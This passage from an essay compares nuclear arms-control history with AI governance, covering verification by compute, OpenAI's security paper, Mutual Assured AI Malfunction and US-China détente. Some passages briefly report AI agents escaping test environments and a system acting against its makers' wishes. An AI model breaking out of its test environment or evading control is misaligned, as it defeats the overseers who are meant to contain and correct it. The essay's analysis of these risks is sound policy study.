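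Research on surprise attacks helps explain why governments ignore warnings that later look obvious. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack in 1941, but they had far more information that pointed elsewhere and could tell the two apart only afterwards. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that such failures are partly unavoidable. A government that responds to more warnings will also respond to more false ones, and after enough false alarms its officials stop paying attention.

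Both works are about warnings of an attack within days or months. These are easier to judge than warnings about a technology, because events soon show whether an attack was coming. Someone who says that an arms race will probably end in disaster may be right to worry even if no disaster happens for decades.

Surveys and experiments can measure how far the public listens to appeals, but not whether appeals change policy. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that 84 to 88 per cent of Americans supported arms-control talks with Russia and China, with little difference by political party, and that people knew little about specific agreements. An experiment that shows some respondents an expert's appeal can reveal whether it changes their answers. But there have been years without talks despite majorities of this size, probably because few people vote on the issue.

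### Other reasons for restraint

Cost mattered most in Moscow. In a 1960 speech that Evangelista quotes, Khrushchev said, "Missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them." Snyder (1988) explains Gorbachev's "new thinking" in similar terms. Gorbachev's economic plans required cheaper military policies and calmer relations with the West, so he and his allies promoted strategic ideas that suited those plans. They could do this because the armed forces had lost much of their power in the ruling coalition. By this account, the experts justified policies the leadership wanted anyway.

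Generals resisted limits on their main programmes but accepted others, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1963. The nuclear balance also mattered, because the Soviets had little reason to accept equal limits while they were far behind. Serious talks on long-range missiles began only when they were catching up.

Allies and enemies gave the superpowers further reasons to agree. Kennedy hoped a test ban would make it harder for China to become a nuclear power, and asked his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev might help keep China from becoming one. Other disputes could delay an agreement that both sides wanted. Johnson was about to announce a summit on strategic arms in August 1968 when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start for another fifteen months.

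Leaders' own convictions are the hardest cause to separate from expert influence. Eisenhower said of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets", a remark Adler takes from a history of the American strategists. Eisenhower did not need a petition to know that war would be a catastrophe. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, contrasts Khrushchev, who often presented coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism, with Gorbachev, who believed that security had to be mutual. But Gorbachev had spent time with people, including Velikhov, who had been discussing common security with Westerners for years, and they may have influenced his belief.

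These rival causes explain why a government wanted restraint at a given time better than they explain the form it took. A shortage of money does not naturally lead to seismic stations in Kazakhstan, and fear of war does not naturally lead to a treaty limiting missile defenses. Outsiders had most influence on the form of restraint, and usually only after something else had made the government want it.

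### Conditions that recur

| Condition | Cases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A leader already wanted something similar | Eisenhower in 1958, Kennedy in 1963, Gorbachev in 1985 | Strong. No appeal here succeeded against a leader's settled wishes. |
| Someone the leader trusted carried the idea | Eisenhower's science committee, Cousins, Velikhov | Strong that it helped. Bohr and Stimson had access and failed, so it was not enough. |
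| The request solved a practical problem for officials | Black boxes, seismic stations, Neff's uranium plan | Fairly strong, because the ideas have known origins, but participants tell many of the stories. |
| Public pressure made doing nothing costly | Fallout in the 1950s, the freeze in the 1980s | Fairly strong for starting talks, weak for deciding their terms. |
| Experts on the other side came to agree | Missile defence by 1972, testing in 1986 | Moderate. The Soviet records are thin. |
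| A recent crisis had frightened both leaders | The 1963 treaty and hotline | Moderate for 1963, weak as a general rule. |
| Enough senators would support the result | The 1963 treaty | Strong for treaties, though presidents could make smaller agreements without the Senate. |

*Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms-control treaties between 1963 and 2021 to find which combinations of circumstances go with success or failure. It finds that the strength of conservative sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* studies American and Russian experts who supported joint nuclear projects in the 1990s. Many of those projects faltered too, and people have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

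The 1952 panel on the hydrogen test met several of the conditions in the table but still failed. The scientists on the Soviet cruiser in 1989 had Gorbachev's support as well, and they also failed. In both cases, nobody with power in Washington wanted what they were offering.

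## How far do nuclear lessons carry over to AI?

A lesson from nuclear history carries over to AI only if whatever produced the result then is also present now. Several of the best-known lessons depend on physical facts, such as the scarcity of bomb fuel. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, could agree on a test ban without inspectors in 1963 because nuclear explosions in the open air send detectable debris across borders. Other lessons concern rival governments, advisers and large organisations, which have changed much less since 1945.

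### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works linking AI with nuclear technology. She kept those that were mainly about AI and drew openly on a nuclear case or theory, and found more through their reference lists. She had 43 works left after dropping those that recommended nothing, argued only for extending existing law to particular military uses of AI, or discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case.

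She sorted them by the problem they address. Some study the early years of nuclear technology. Toby Ord, for example, looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. He thinks the key ideas would leak even with security like that of Los Alamos, and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for safety. Others study strategy between rival states. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines an arms race with a race for a patent, and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

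Works on international institutions often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, though most also stress its limits. Works on domestic regulation are the most hopeful. They borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations and other risky industries. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a preset level.

Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison gives writers concepts for describing competition over AI, such as deterrence and stability, and cautions, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, as well as institutions to copy. It also makes ambitious options, such as an international monopoly over key resources, easier to discuss, because governments once discussed something similar. She argues that none of these uses requires AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike, so critics who only list the differences miss much of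 the analogy's value.

That seems right about concepts and options, although even a bad analogy can suggest new ones. It is less convincing about cautions. Anyone who says the Baruch Plan warns against AI agreements that preserve one country's lead is predicting that a rival today would refuse for the same reason the Soviet Union did, which requires the two rivals to be alike in that respect. Hatz replies that differences can also produce a caution, as when scholars find that IAEA safeguards would not suit software. But that caution comes mostly from knowledge of software.

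The review maps arguments but does not test them. If many papers propose controlling AI chips as governments control uranium, the idea is popular but may not work. The selection rules also favour the analogy, because a scholar who thought nuclear history useless for AI would have little reason to write a paper drawing lessons from it. All 43 works draw on the same history, which Zaidi and Dafoe call the problem of having a sample of one.

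### Eight differences and what they weaken

Companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments directed the development of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable held in Washington on 10 February with more than 60 people from government, industry and research. They compared the Manhattan Project, at under $50 billion, with more than $400 billion of investment in AI data centres. Several argued that talk of a new Manhattan Project obscures the fact that the US government is not the main builder of AI systems, and so cannot manage the problem through secrecy or direct control. This weakens the lesson that an adviser's main task is to convince a leader. Velikhov needed only Gorbachev's approval to put American instruments beside a Soviet test site, but a president who became convinced about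 AI would still have to make companies comply. Companies helped build nuclear weapons too, but under government control. DuPont built the Hanford plutonium plant on the government's orders and with its money. The difference with AI is in who gives the orders and who pays, which a government can change by law.

The second difference is that AI has uses almost everywhere. In 1949 a ban on the hydrogen bomb looked feasible partly because nobody knew of a peaceful use for the reaction. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, says that the United States and China both make a "category error" when they treat AI as a class of weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear framework raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Both objections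 are stronger against banning AI, or putting all of it under international control, than against limiting particular uses. But compliance with narrow limits can be hard to check too. Lin (2025) expects agreements on AI in nuclear weapons systems to fail because of the difficulty of verification, even with highly intrusive inspections.

AI models also differ from bombs in that a thief who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as he likes. The inspectors proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report could have looked for illicit uranium mines, but once a developer has published a model, inspectors have no comparable site to look for. This weakens the lesson that guarding the material is enough to slow the spread of the technology.

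It is also hard to say when an AI system has become dangerous. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the roundtable, notes that only two isotopes are suitable for bomb cores. The IAEA can therefore define a "significant quantity" of each, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Nobody can set an equivalent threshold for computing power, because data, training methods and design matter as well. Suppose better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year. A limit set today at the level a dangerous system requires would be 32 times too high in five years, while the plutonium threshold would still hold. Panda adds that the world might not hear of an AI breakthrough, whereas everyone heard about Hiroshima. The 1963 lesson that rivals should ban what they can detect from outside may therefore not carry over to AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also starts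 his warnings for AI from the test-ban talks, which stalled over a single number.

The move from discovering fission to bombing Hiroshima was also fast, though many writers call the speed of AI unprecedented. But the physics of 1945 still applied when the IAEA began work in 1957 and when the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a description of a dangerous system that took ten years to negotiate would be obsolete. Governments therefore have less reason to expect that AI institutions can mature as slowly as the nuclear ones did. Hatz suspects that even the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

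Experts also disagree about the danger AI poses. After August 1945, it was clear that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, and the arguments were about politics. The roundtable's participants called the catastrophic risks of nuclear use certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI uncertain, changing and spread across civilian and military life. Deterrence and arms control both relied on rivals fearing much the same thing, so their lessons apply less well where rivals don't share a fear. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security institute CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war, and warns that stressing sudden catastrophe encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Scientists have argued about nuclear winter for more than forty years, so the comparison implies that disagreement about AI's dangers could also last for decades.

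AI has not had an event like Hiroshima. A September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which Minval carries in Russian, argues that policymakers must win public support while the danger is still abstract. It acknowledges that recent reports of models escaping their test environments alarmed Washington, but argues that incidents so remote from most people's lives probably can't sustain political pressure. Panda thinks such an event may never come, and that AI may spread as electricity and aviation did. If so, there may be no brief opening for bold plans, as there was in 1945 and 1946. But Hiroshima did less to bring about nuclear control than people tend to assume, since the talks that followed it failed and lasting limits came only after later scares.

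The last difference is that an AI system, unlike a warhead, may act against its makers' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test in July 2026. This weakens deterrence, which works by threatening people who control their weapons. It also makes safeguards harder to trust if their designers assumed the system would stay passive. But it might strengthen one lesson from nuclear history, that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline because both feared a war that neither intended, and rival governments might cooperate on AI because both fear systems that neither can control.

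### The critics at their strongest

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares the head of an AI company to a president ordering a nuclear launch. Each can decide almost alone, and the executive's decision may be to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is useful for showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility, but it fails because the two face different restraints. Voters choose a president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors. The nuclear restraints may be weaker than they sound, as Gibbons partly concedes, because an impeachment takes weeks and a launch takes minutes.

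Gibbons's next argument is harder to answer. The US armed forces try to keep every warhead "safe, secure, and under positive control", a standard they call surety, but AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their systems. Gibbons argues that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should be protected as well as warheads are, though she doubts this is possible. For now, she wants stricter test environments, and she thinks public safety may also require delaying releases and setting firm limits on AI that improves itself.

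Gibbons uses nuclear practice as a standard and finds that AI companies fall short of it. Her argument is conditional, so a company that considers its models no more dangerous than other software could accept all of her reasoning without changing its practices.

The Foreign Affairs essay goes further and questions whether the nuclear order deserves its reputation. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which included promises of protection and threats to withdraw it. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to withstand the pressure, and built it. China and France, which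 the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, did not join the treaty until 1992.

The essay treats the absence of nuclear war with similar suspicion. During the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Ferguson (2026) writes in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* that AI needs the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. But if luck did much of the stabilising, copying the doctrine will not reproduce the result.

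This is the strongest of the four or five current criticisms, because it would hold even if AI were exactly like uranium. It weakens the case for copying the IAEA or the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than it weakens the comparison as a whole. The essay's own examples suggest instead that a powerful state could often stop others from building a bomb when it had something they needed. South Korea and Taiwan needed American protection, and access to advanced chips might provide similar leverage now. The essay mentions a proposal by Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind to allow only countries with good enough domestic regulation to own powerful chips. Cost is a less promising parallel, because AI companies expect to earn money from their systems, while a Swedish bomb would have earned none.

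The roundtable's participants were more moderate. They thought the comparison informative but incomplete, and doubted that anyone could build an AI version of the whole non-proliferation system. They preferred to start with small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular meetings of experts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb promised not to build it in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Panda thinks it would be hard to find promises that balance as well for countries that have advanced AI, those close to it and those far behind. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, paid for the event, but there is no obvious sign that its funding shaped this moderate conclusion. The published summary does not show how many participants held each view.

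Others who doubt the comparison also seek measures less ambitious than a treaty. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that tens of firms in many countries were developing AI, and that governments should work on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock the technology down. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) say that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The United States did settle domestic control of atomic energy first, though this somewhat weakened the international plan.

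### What chips and data centres can reveal

The best reply to these critics is that AI depends on physical hardware. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control computing hardware in ways they cannot control data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around ten per cent. Companies also need chips to run a model for millions of customers, so stealing a model's weights does not automatically give the thief the capacity to use them on that scale.

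Mauricio Baker studied how well verification had worked in nuclear arms control. He concluded that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements if governments focused on chips and developed the technical methods and institutions early. Developing them early would be difficult, since seismologists and diplomats took decades to get that far with nuclear tests.

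Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel with uranium has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder to detect. A developer who publishes a model's weights can also undo much of what hardware controls achieved. Even if inspectors found every large data centre, they would still have to work out whether each one was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Reactors posed the same problem in 1946, and Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for new technologies. For AI, international ownership would require some of the world's richest companies to give up their most valuable property, and the United States would have to agree.

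The reply therefore refutes the claim that outsiders cannot observe AI at all. It gives less support to a treaty that limits what models can do, because a chip count measures how much someone could compute, not what they have made.

### Three other precedents

Nuclear technology is only one possible comparison for AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, also considers the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose all four because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways.

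The US government paid for the early internet and was one of its first customers, then deliberately left its development to others. This led to rapid innovation, but the government lost control. For example, the engineers who set the internet's standards once refused an American request to change them to give officials lawful access to communications.

Encryption is the closest of the four to copyable software, and Vermeer treats it as a warning. For about two decades the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and American companies lost sales. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes that these options had caused.

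Biologists did better for a while. In the 1970s they voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming them. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genes, which violated his country's regulations. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped him.

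Vermeer concludes that the nuclear model may suit AI that could do broad harm, costs a great deal to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. He prefers the genetic-engineering model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, and the internet model for AI that poses little risk. The largest AI systems of 2026 clearly meet the cost condition and partly meet the one about physical assets, but experts still dispute how much harm they could do. Once a developer publishes a powerful model, however, it starts to look more like the genetic-engineering case. Unlike uranium, an AI system can therefore move from one category to another within hours.

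Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* goes further than Vermeer and predicts that artificial general intelligence will follow the path of earlier information technologies rather than weapons. The history of encryption suggests what that would mean for export controls on software.

### Lesson by lesson

The table gives verdicts on how well lessons from the nuclear record apply to AI as it stood in 2026. Reasonable people could dispute several of these verdicts.

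| Nuclear lesson | Similarity it depends on | Does the similarity hold for AI in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Control the scarce material | Every dangerous project needs a physical input that outsiders can find | Partly. Training the largest models takes vast numbers of chips, but copying one does not. |
| Ban what rivals can detect from outside | The forbidden act gives off a clear signal | Mostly not. A large data centre is visible, but its work is not. |
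| Do not expect a rival to accept lasting inferiority | A leader, and a rival able to build the technology itself | Yes, between the United States and China |
| Convince the leader and policy will follow | The government runs the programme | Weakly in the United States, where companies own the systems |
| Secrecy protects bad assumptions | A few people decide, using information that others lack | Largely. Companies choose what to disclose, though staff can resign and speak out. |
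| Forecasts fail when they leave out a whole cause | Experts only partly understand what they are forecasting | Yes, and probably more than in 1945 |
| Fear of retaliation can keep the peace | Governments that control their weapons and fear the same damage | Doubtful, although proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assume something like it |
| Confusion and bad organisation cause near-disasters | Complex organisations working under pressure | Yes |
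| A shock opens a short window for bold plans | An event that ends the argument about the danger | Not so far |

The lesson about inferiority is the most immediately useful. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also covers, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. American firms hold about seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms, so China would see an agreement to freeze everyone at present levels in much the same way. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be.

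## What new strategic thinking on AI is being called for, and does it hold up?

Several writers have tried to describe what a stable balance between countries with advanced AI might look like. Some propose that governments threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Others want arms control between the United States and China, or a single international body in charge of the most advanced systems. Many American officials and executives think the safest course is to stay ahead. In 1946 Bernard Brodie asked what armed forces were for in a world with atomic bombs. He answered that they were for averting wars, and from that governments could work out which forces to build first. His question is a good test of all these ideas, because a strategy for AI should likewise set out what a government wants AI for.

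### OpenAI's list of unknowns

In February 2026, OpenAI published one of the most direct appeals for new thinking, *AI and International Security*. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) compare the present with the early Cold War, when a group of powerful technologies made governments rethink their security. That rethinking took decades, new academic disciplines and, they think, a lot of luck. They want AI companies to tell officials what the technology can do, as nuclear scientists once did.

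All four authors wrote for OpenAI, which sells AI. They interviewed 18 people, all with American affiliations, including three leaders of the Los Alamos laboratory, two retired generals, a former navy secretary and OpenAI's own chief economist. The interviews therefore show what worries part of the American security establishment, not what Chinese or European officials think. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the future or knew the best course. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

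The authors describe three ways in which AI could change relations between countries, and list what nobody yet knows about each:

1. **Deterrence and the use of force.** Will AI speed up military science? How much cheaper will it make cyber, chemical and biological attacks? Could it devise better strategies than people can?
2. **National resources.** Will computing power decide which countries are strong? How much of it do the important abilities require, and how fast will the cost fall?
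3. **Knowledge of rivals.** Could AI work out secrets from unprotected information? Will it force leaders to decide faster? Could a country make major discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders see almost nothing?

Their main example concerns the submarines that provide second-strike capability. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, the field would have made a century's progress by 2040, and the United States might not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. The tenfold figure is only a supposition. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that could make submarine detectors more practical, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

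Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, is more certain in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026). He argues that AI can already combine data from satellites, drones and hacked phones to track targets that used to survive by moving, such as missile launchers, ships and leaders. He compares this to a car insurer's phone app that learns a customer's habits well enough to tell when a teenager is driving. He adds that nuclear weapons are again part of competition between countries, and that advanced technology has spread to places that used to lack it. He expects governments to discover the resulting dangers as they go along.

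But finding some submarines is much easier than finding all of them. Suppose a country has twelve at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds all twelve only about 28 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 12). If the chance of locating each one rises to 99 per cent, the attacker finds all twelve about 89 per cent of the time. Deterrence could therefore survive a great deal of progress in sensors and then weaken quickly. The chances might not be independent, though, because a breakthrough could expose every submarine of the same design at once. And a government might panic long before its submarines were vulnerable.

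Pruet and colleagues also explain why it matters whether AI improves gradually or in jumps. Suppose a country that is behind would lose 30 units by attacking its rival's data centres, because the rival would hit back. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, it might lose only 10 by falling behind, so it waits. If the first country past some threshold could dominate the others, it might lose 100. An attack that was sure to work would then look worthwhile if the weaker country saw more than a 30 per cent chance that its rival was about to pass the threshold. The two situations might look alike until the jump happens. AI could also be "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in a few fields such as cybersecurity.

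The paper warns that uncertainty may have produced a "false stability", in which governments put off expensive preparations because experts disagree. It proposes tracking how much AI output each country could sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computers in an emergency. It argues that the arrival date matters little because two years and ten are both short compared with the time institutions take to change.

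Most of this is sensible, and the questions are specific enough that research could answer some of them. But the paper is a research programme and leaves the choice of strategy to others. It also suits OpenAI, because it gives AI companies a central role and proposes no limit on what they build. OpenAI is better placed than almost anyone to say how much computing a given ability takes, yet the paper offers no new measurements of OpenAI's models.

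### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

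1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even be able to disarm its nuclear rivals. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the system peacefully.
3. They would therefore prepare to stop the project. They could begin by secretly spoiling training runs, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres or their power supplies.
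4. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers.
5. A government that expected this response would hold back, or would let its rivals check what it was doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that sabotage would work because the largest data centres cost billions and give off too much heat to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may be the default, and notes that countries have often sabotaged rivals' military projects. It adds that the regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

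Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each country's weapons can survive an attack, but MAIM depends on each country's AI projects staying vulnerable, because a threat of sabotage deters only if it can be carried out. Any government that takes the threat seriously has a reason to protect its data centres, which weakens the arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid such protection where it would look like a drastic escalation.

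They also accept that MAIM means acting before a rival succeeds, whereas MAD means retaliating after an attack. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison does not help them much because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States have them.

### The critics of MAIM

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, tests the proposal against the usual requirements for deterrence. The country making the threat must communicate a clear red line, and others must believe it will carry out its threat if they cross that line. The paper concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Wildeford similarly argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the red line is unclear. Everyone would know if a nuclear attack had happened,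 but "too close to superintelligence" could mean many things.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also think an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line. But companies already use AI to help with AI research and could automate the rest gradually. A foreign government would have to know how much of the work people still did, and satellite photographs would not show that. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

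The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a country. Abecassis and a group led by Iskander Rehman at RAND point out that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it. Suppose success would be worth 100 and sabotage would mean a loss of 10. A country that cares only about the average result should go ahead if it has more than about a 9 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. To deter it, its rivals would need to be almost certain that their sabotage would work, or to threaten further punishment that could widen the conflict.

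Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, because it would push the rival towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions. They may be right, but slowing a rival down falls short of deterring it, and the protection the rival buys makes the next threat weaker.

Computing may also become harder to find and attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if large AI projects become able to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes will be the only way left to stop them, which would be dangerously unstable. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that developers may be able to avoid detection by running computations more slowly or across several sites. The size of today's biggest data centres supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument,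 but MAIM would have to keep working for years.

Rehman's group worries most about escalation, since a government with poor intelligence might attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because rivals would fear each other's projects anyway. But a doctrine of sabotage would also give each country a reason to plant hidden software in the other's data centres in advance. A country that found such software might conclude that an attack was coming, which is the kind of mutual fear Schelling described in 1958.

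### What would a monitor see?

Suppose there are 1,000 AI projects and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are dangerous. A monitoring system flags 80 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 40 dangerous projects, misses ten, and flags 95 harmless ones. About 70 per cent of the flagged projects (95 out of 135) are harmless, because harmless projects are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

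A second check would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would again flag 32 of the dangerous projects and nine or ten of the harmless ones. About 23 per cent of the remaining suspects would be harmless, but the system would have missed 18 dangerous projects. In practice, the two checks' mistakes would often have a common cause, such as a false rumour that reached both teams of analysts.

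The numbers of projects and errors are invented, and the result depends heavily on the project numbers. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and if half of the projects under watch were dangerous, only about 11 per cent of the flagged ones would be harmless. But no government knows the true share of dangerous projects. The calculation also supports MAIM's requirement to start with mild responses. Asking 95 harmless developers to explain themselves would do little harm, but bombing even one of their data centres could start a war.

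Seismologists had a similar problem detecting underground nuclear tests, because earthquakes are far more common, but better instruments helped them tell the two apart. If the false alarm rate in the example fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, only about one of 41 flagged projects would be harmless. It is less clear what would produce that improvement for AI, because a dangerous training run can look just like a harmless one from outside. Inspectors might need to see the code or question the staff.

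A nuclear test also leaves more time to respond. When the Americans detected the Soviet test of 1949, they learned that the Soviets had a working bomb, but they did not have to act immediately. Under MAIM, a government would have to act before the dangerous system existed, based on a guess about what the project would become.

### Détente with China

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. China had nothing comparable when he wrote in June 2026, and he thinks its leaders could reasonably fear an American cyberattack. They might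 respond by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

He wants the two countries to use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as powerful as Mythos, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb from the late 1960s. He also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

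Ferguson admits that the Soviets would not discuss arms limits until they had caught up. He thinks China should talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb. Weakness gives a country a reason to negotiate and a reason to catch up first. Chinese leaders would probably want to know whether an agreement would let them close the gap, and Ferguson does not say. He also does not explain how either side would check what the other was training.

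His timetable is another difficulty. He cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source models and foreign programmes would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Negotiators took five years to get from the first expert meeting on nuclear testing to a partial ban. An agreement on models as capable as Mythos would probably come too late, so negotiators would have to target a level of capability that no model had reached yet, which is much harder to define.

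In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) starts with nuclear weapons themselves. Writing for the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control agreements, Kimball says a more dangerous era lies ahead without new restraints on the arsenals that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading. Such restraints would not limit AI in general, but governments have decades of practice in counting missiles, and these are the weapons that would do the most harm if an AI system misled someone.

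### A small club or a single owner

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare several ways of governing AI that could change the balance of power. Of these, a non-proliferation regime has the best historical record. A few countries would keep the most advanced AI, agree on how to use it, and compensate the others, perhaps by letting them use the systems remotely without owning them. Great powers tend to like such regimes because they keep their advantages and don't have to admit many inspectors. But they also have reasons to ignore cheating by allies, and their companies want to sell abroad.

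Such a club would not stop its members from racing one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the club would work best if the reward for taking risks shrank over time, as it did with nuclear weapons once countries had secure second-strike forces. Nobody knows whether the reward will shrink with AI.

Inspectors could also enforce limits on the great powers, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology when they had no substitute for it. Governments gave up biological weapons partly because they had nuclear ones, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable. Under any such agreement, inspectors would have to detect cheating before the cheater gained an advantage. The agreement would also have to leave no great power worse off if it collapsed, and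 neither the American nor the Soviet plan of 1946 met that condition.

Their boldest option is an international monopoly modelled on the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal plan. One body would control the supply of advanced chips, or enough of it that nobody could build the most powerful systems without it. Any very large training run outside the monopoly would then be a violation, as a private uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Most of the false alarms in the monitoring example would therefore disappear.

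The monopoly would be dangerous because whoever captured it would have enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting its data centres where any major power could destroy them, or requiring several countries to turn digital "keys" before a training run could start. This resembles MAIM, except that everyone would have agreed to the vulnerability in advance. Better training methods would also make the monopoly harder to enforce. In computer vision, the computing needed to train a model of given ability has halved about every six months. At that rate it would fall to one sixty-fourth in three years, and the monopoly would have to control ever more ordinary machines. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which of these arrangements is most feasible.

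### The case for staying ahead

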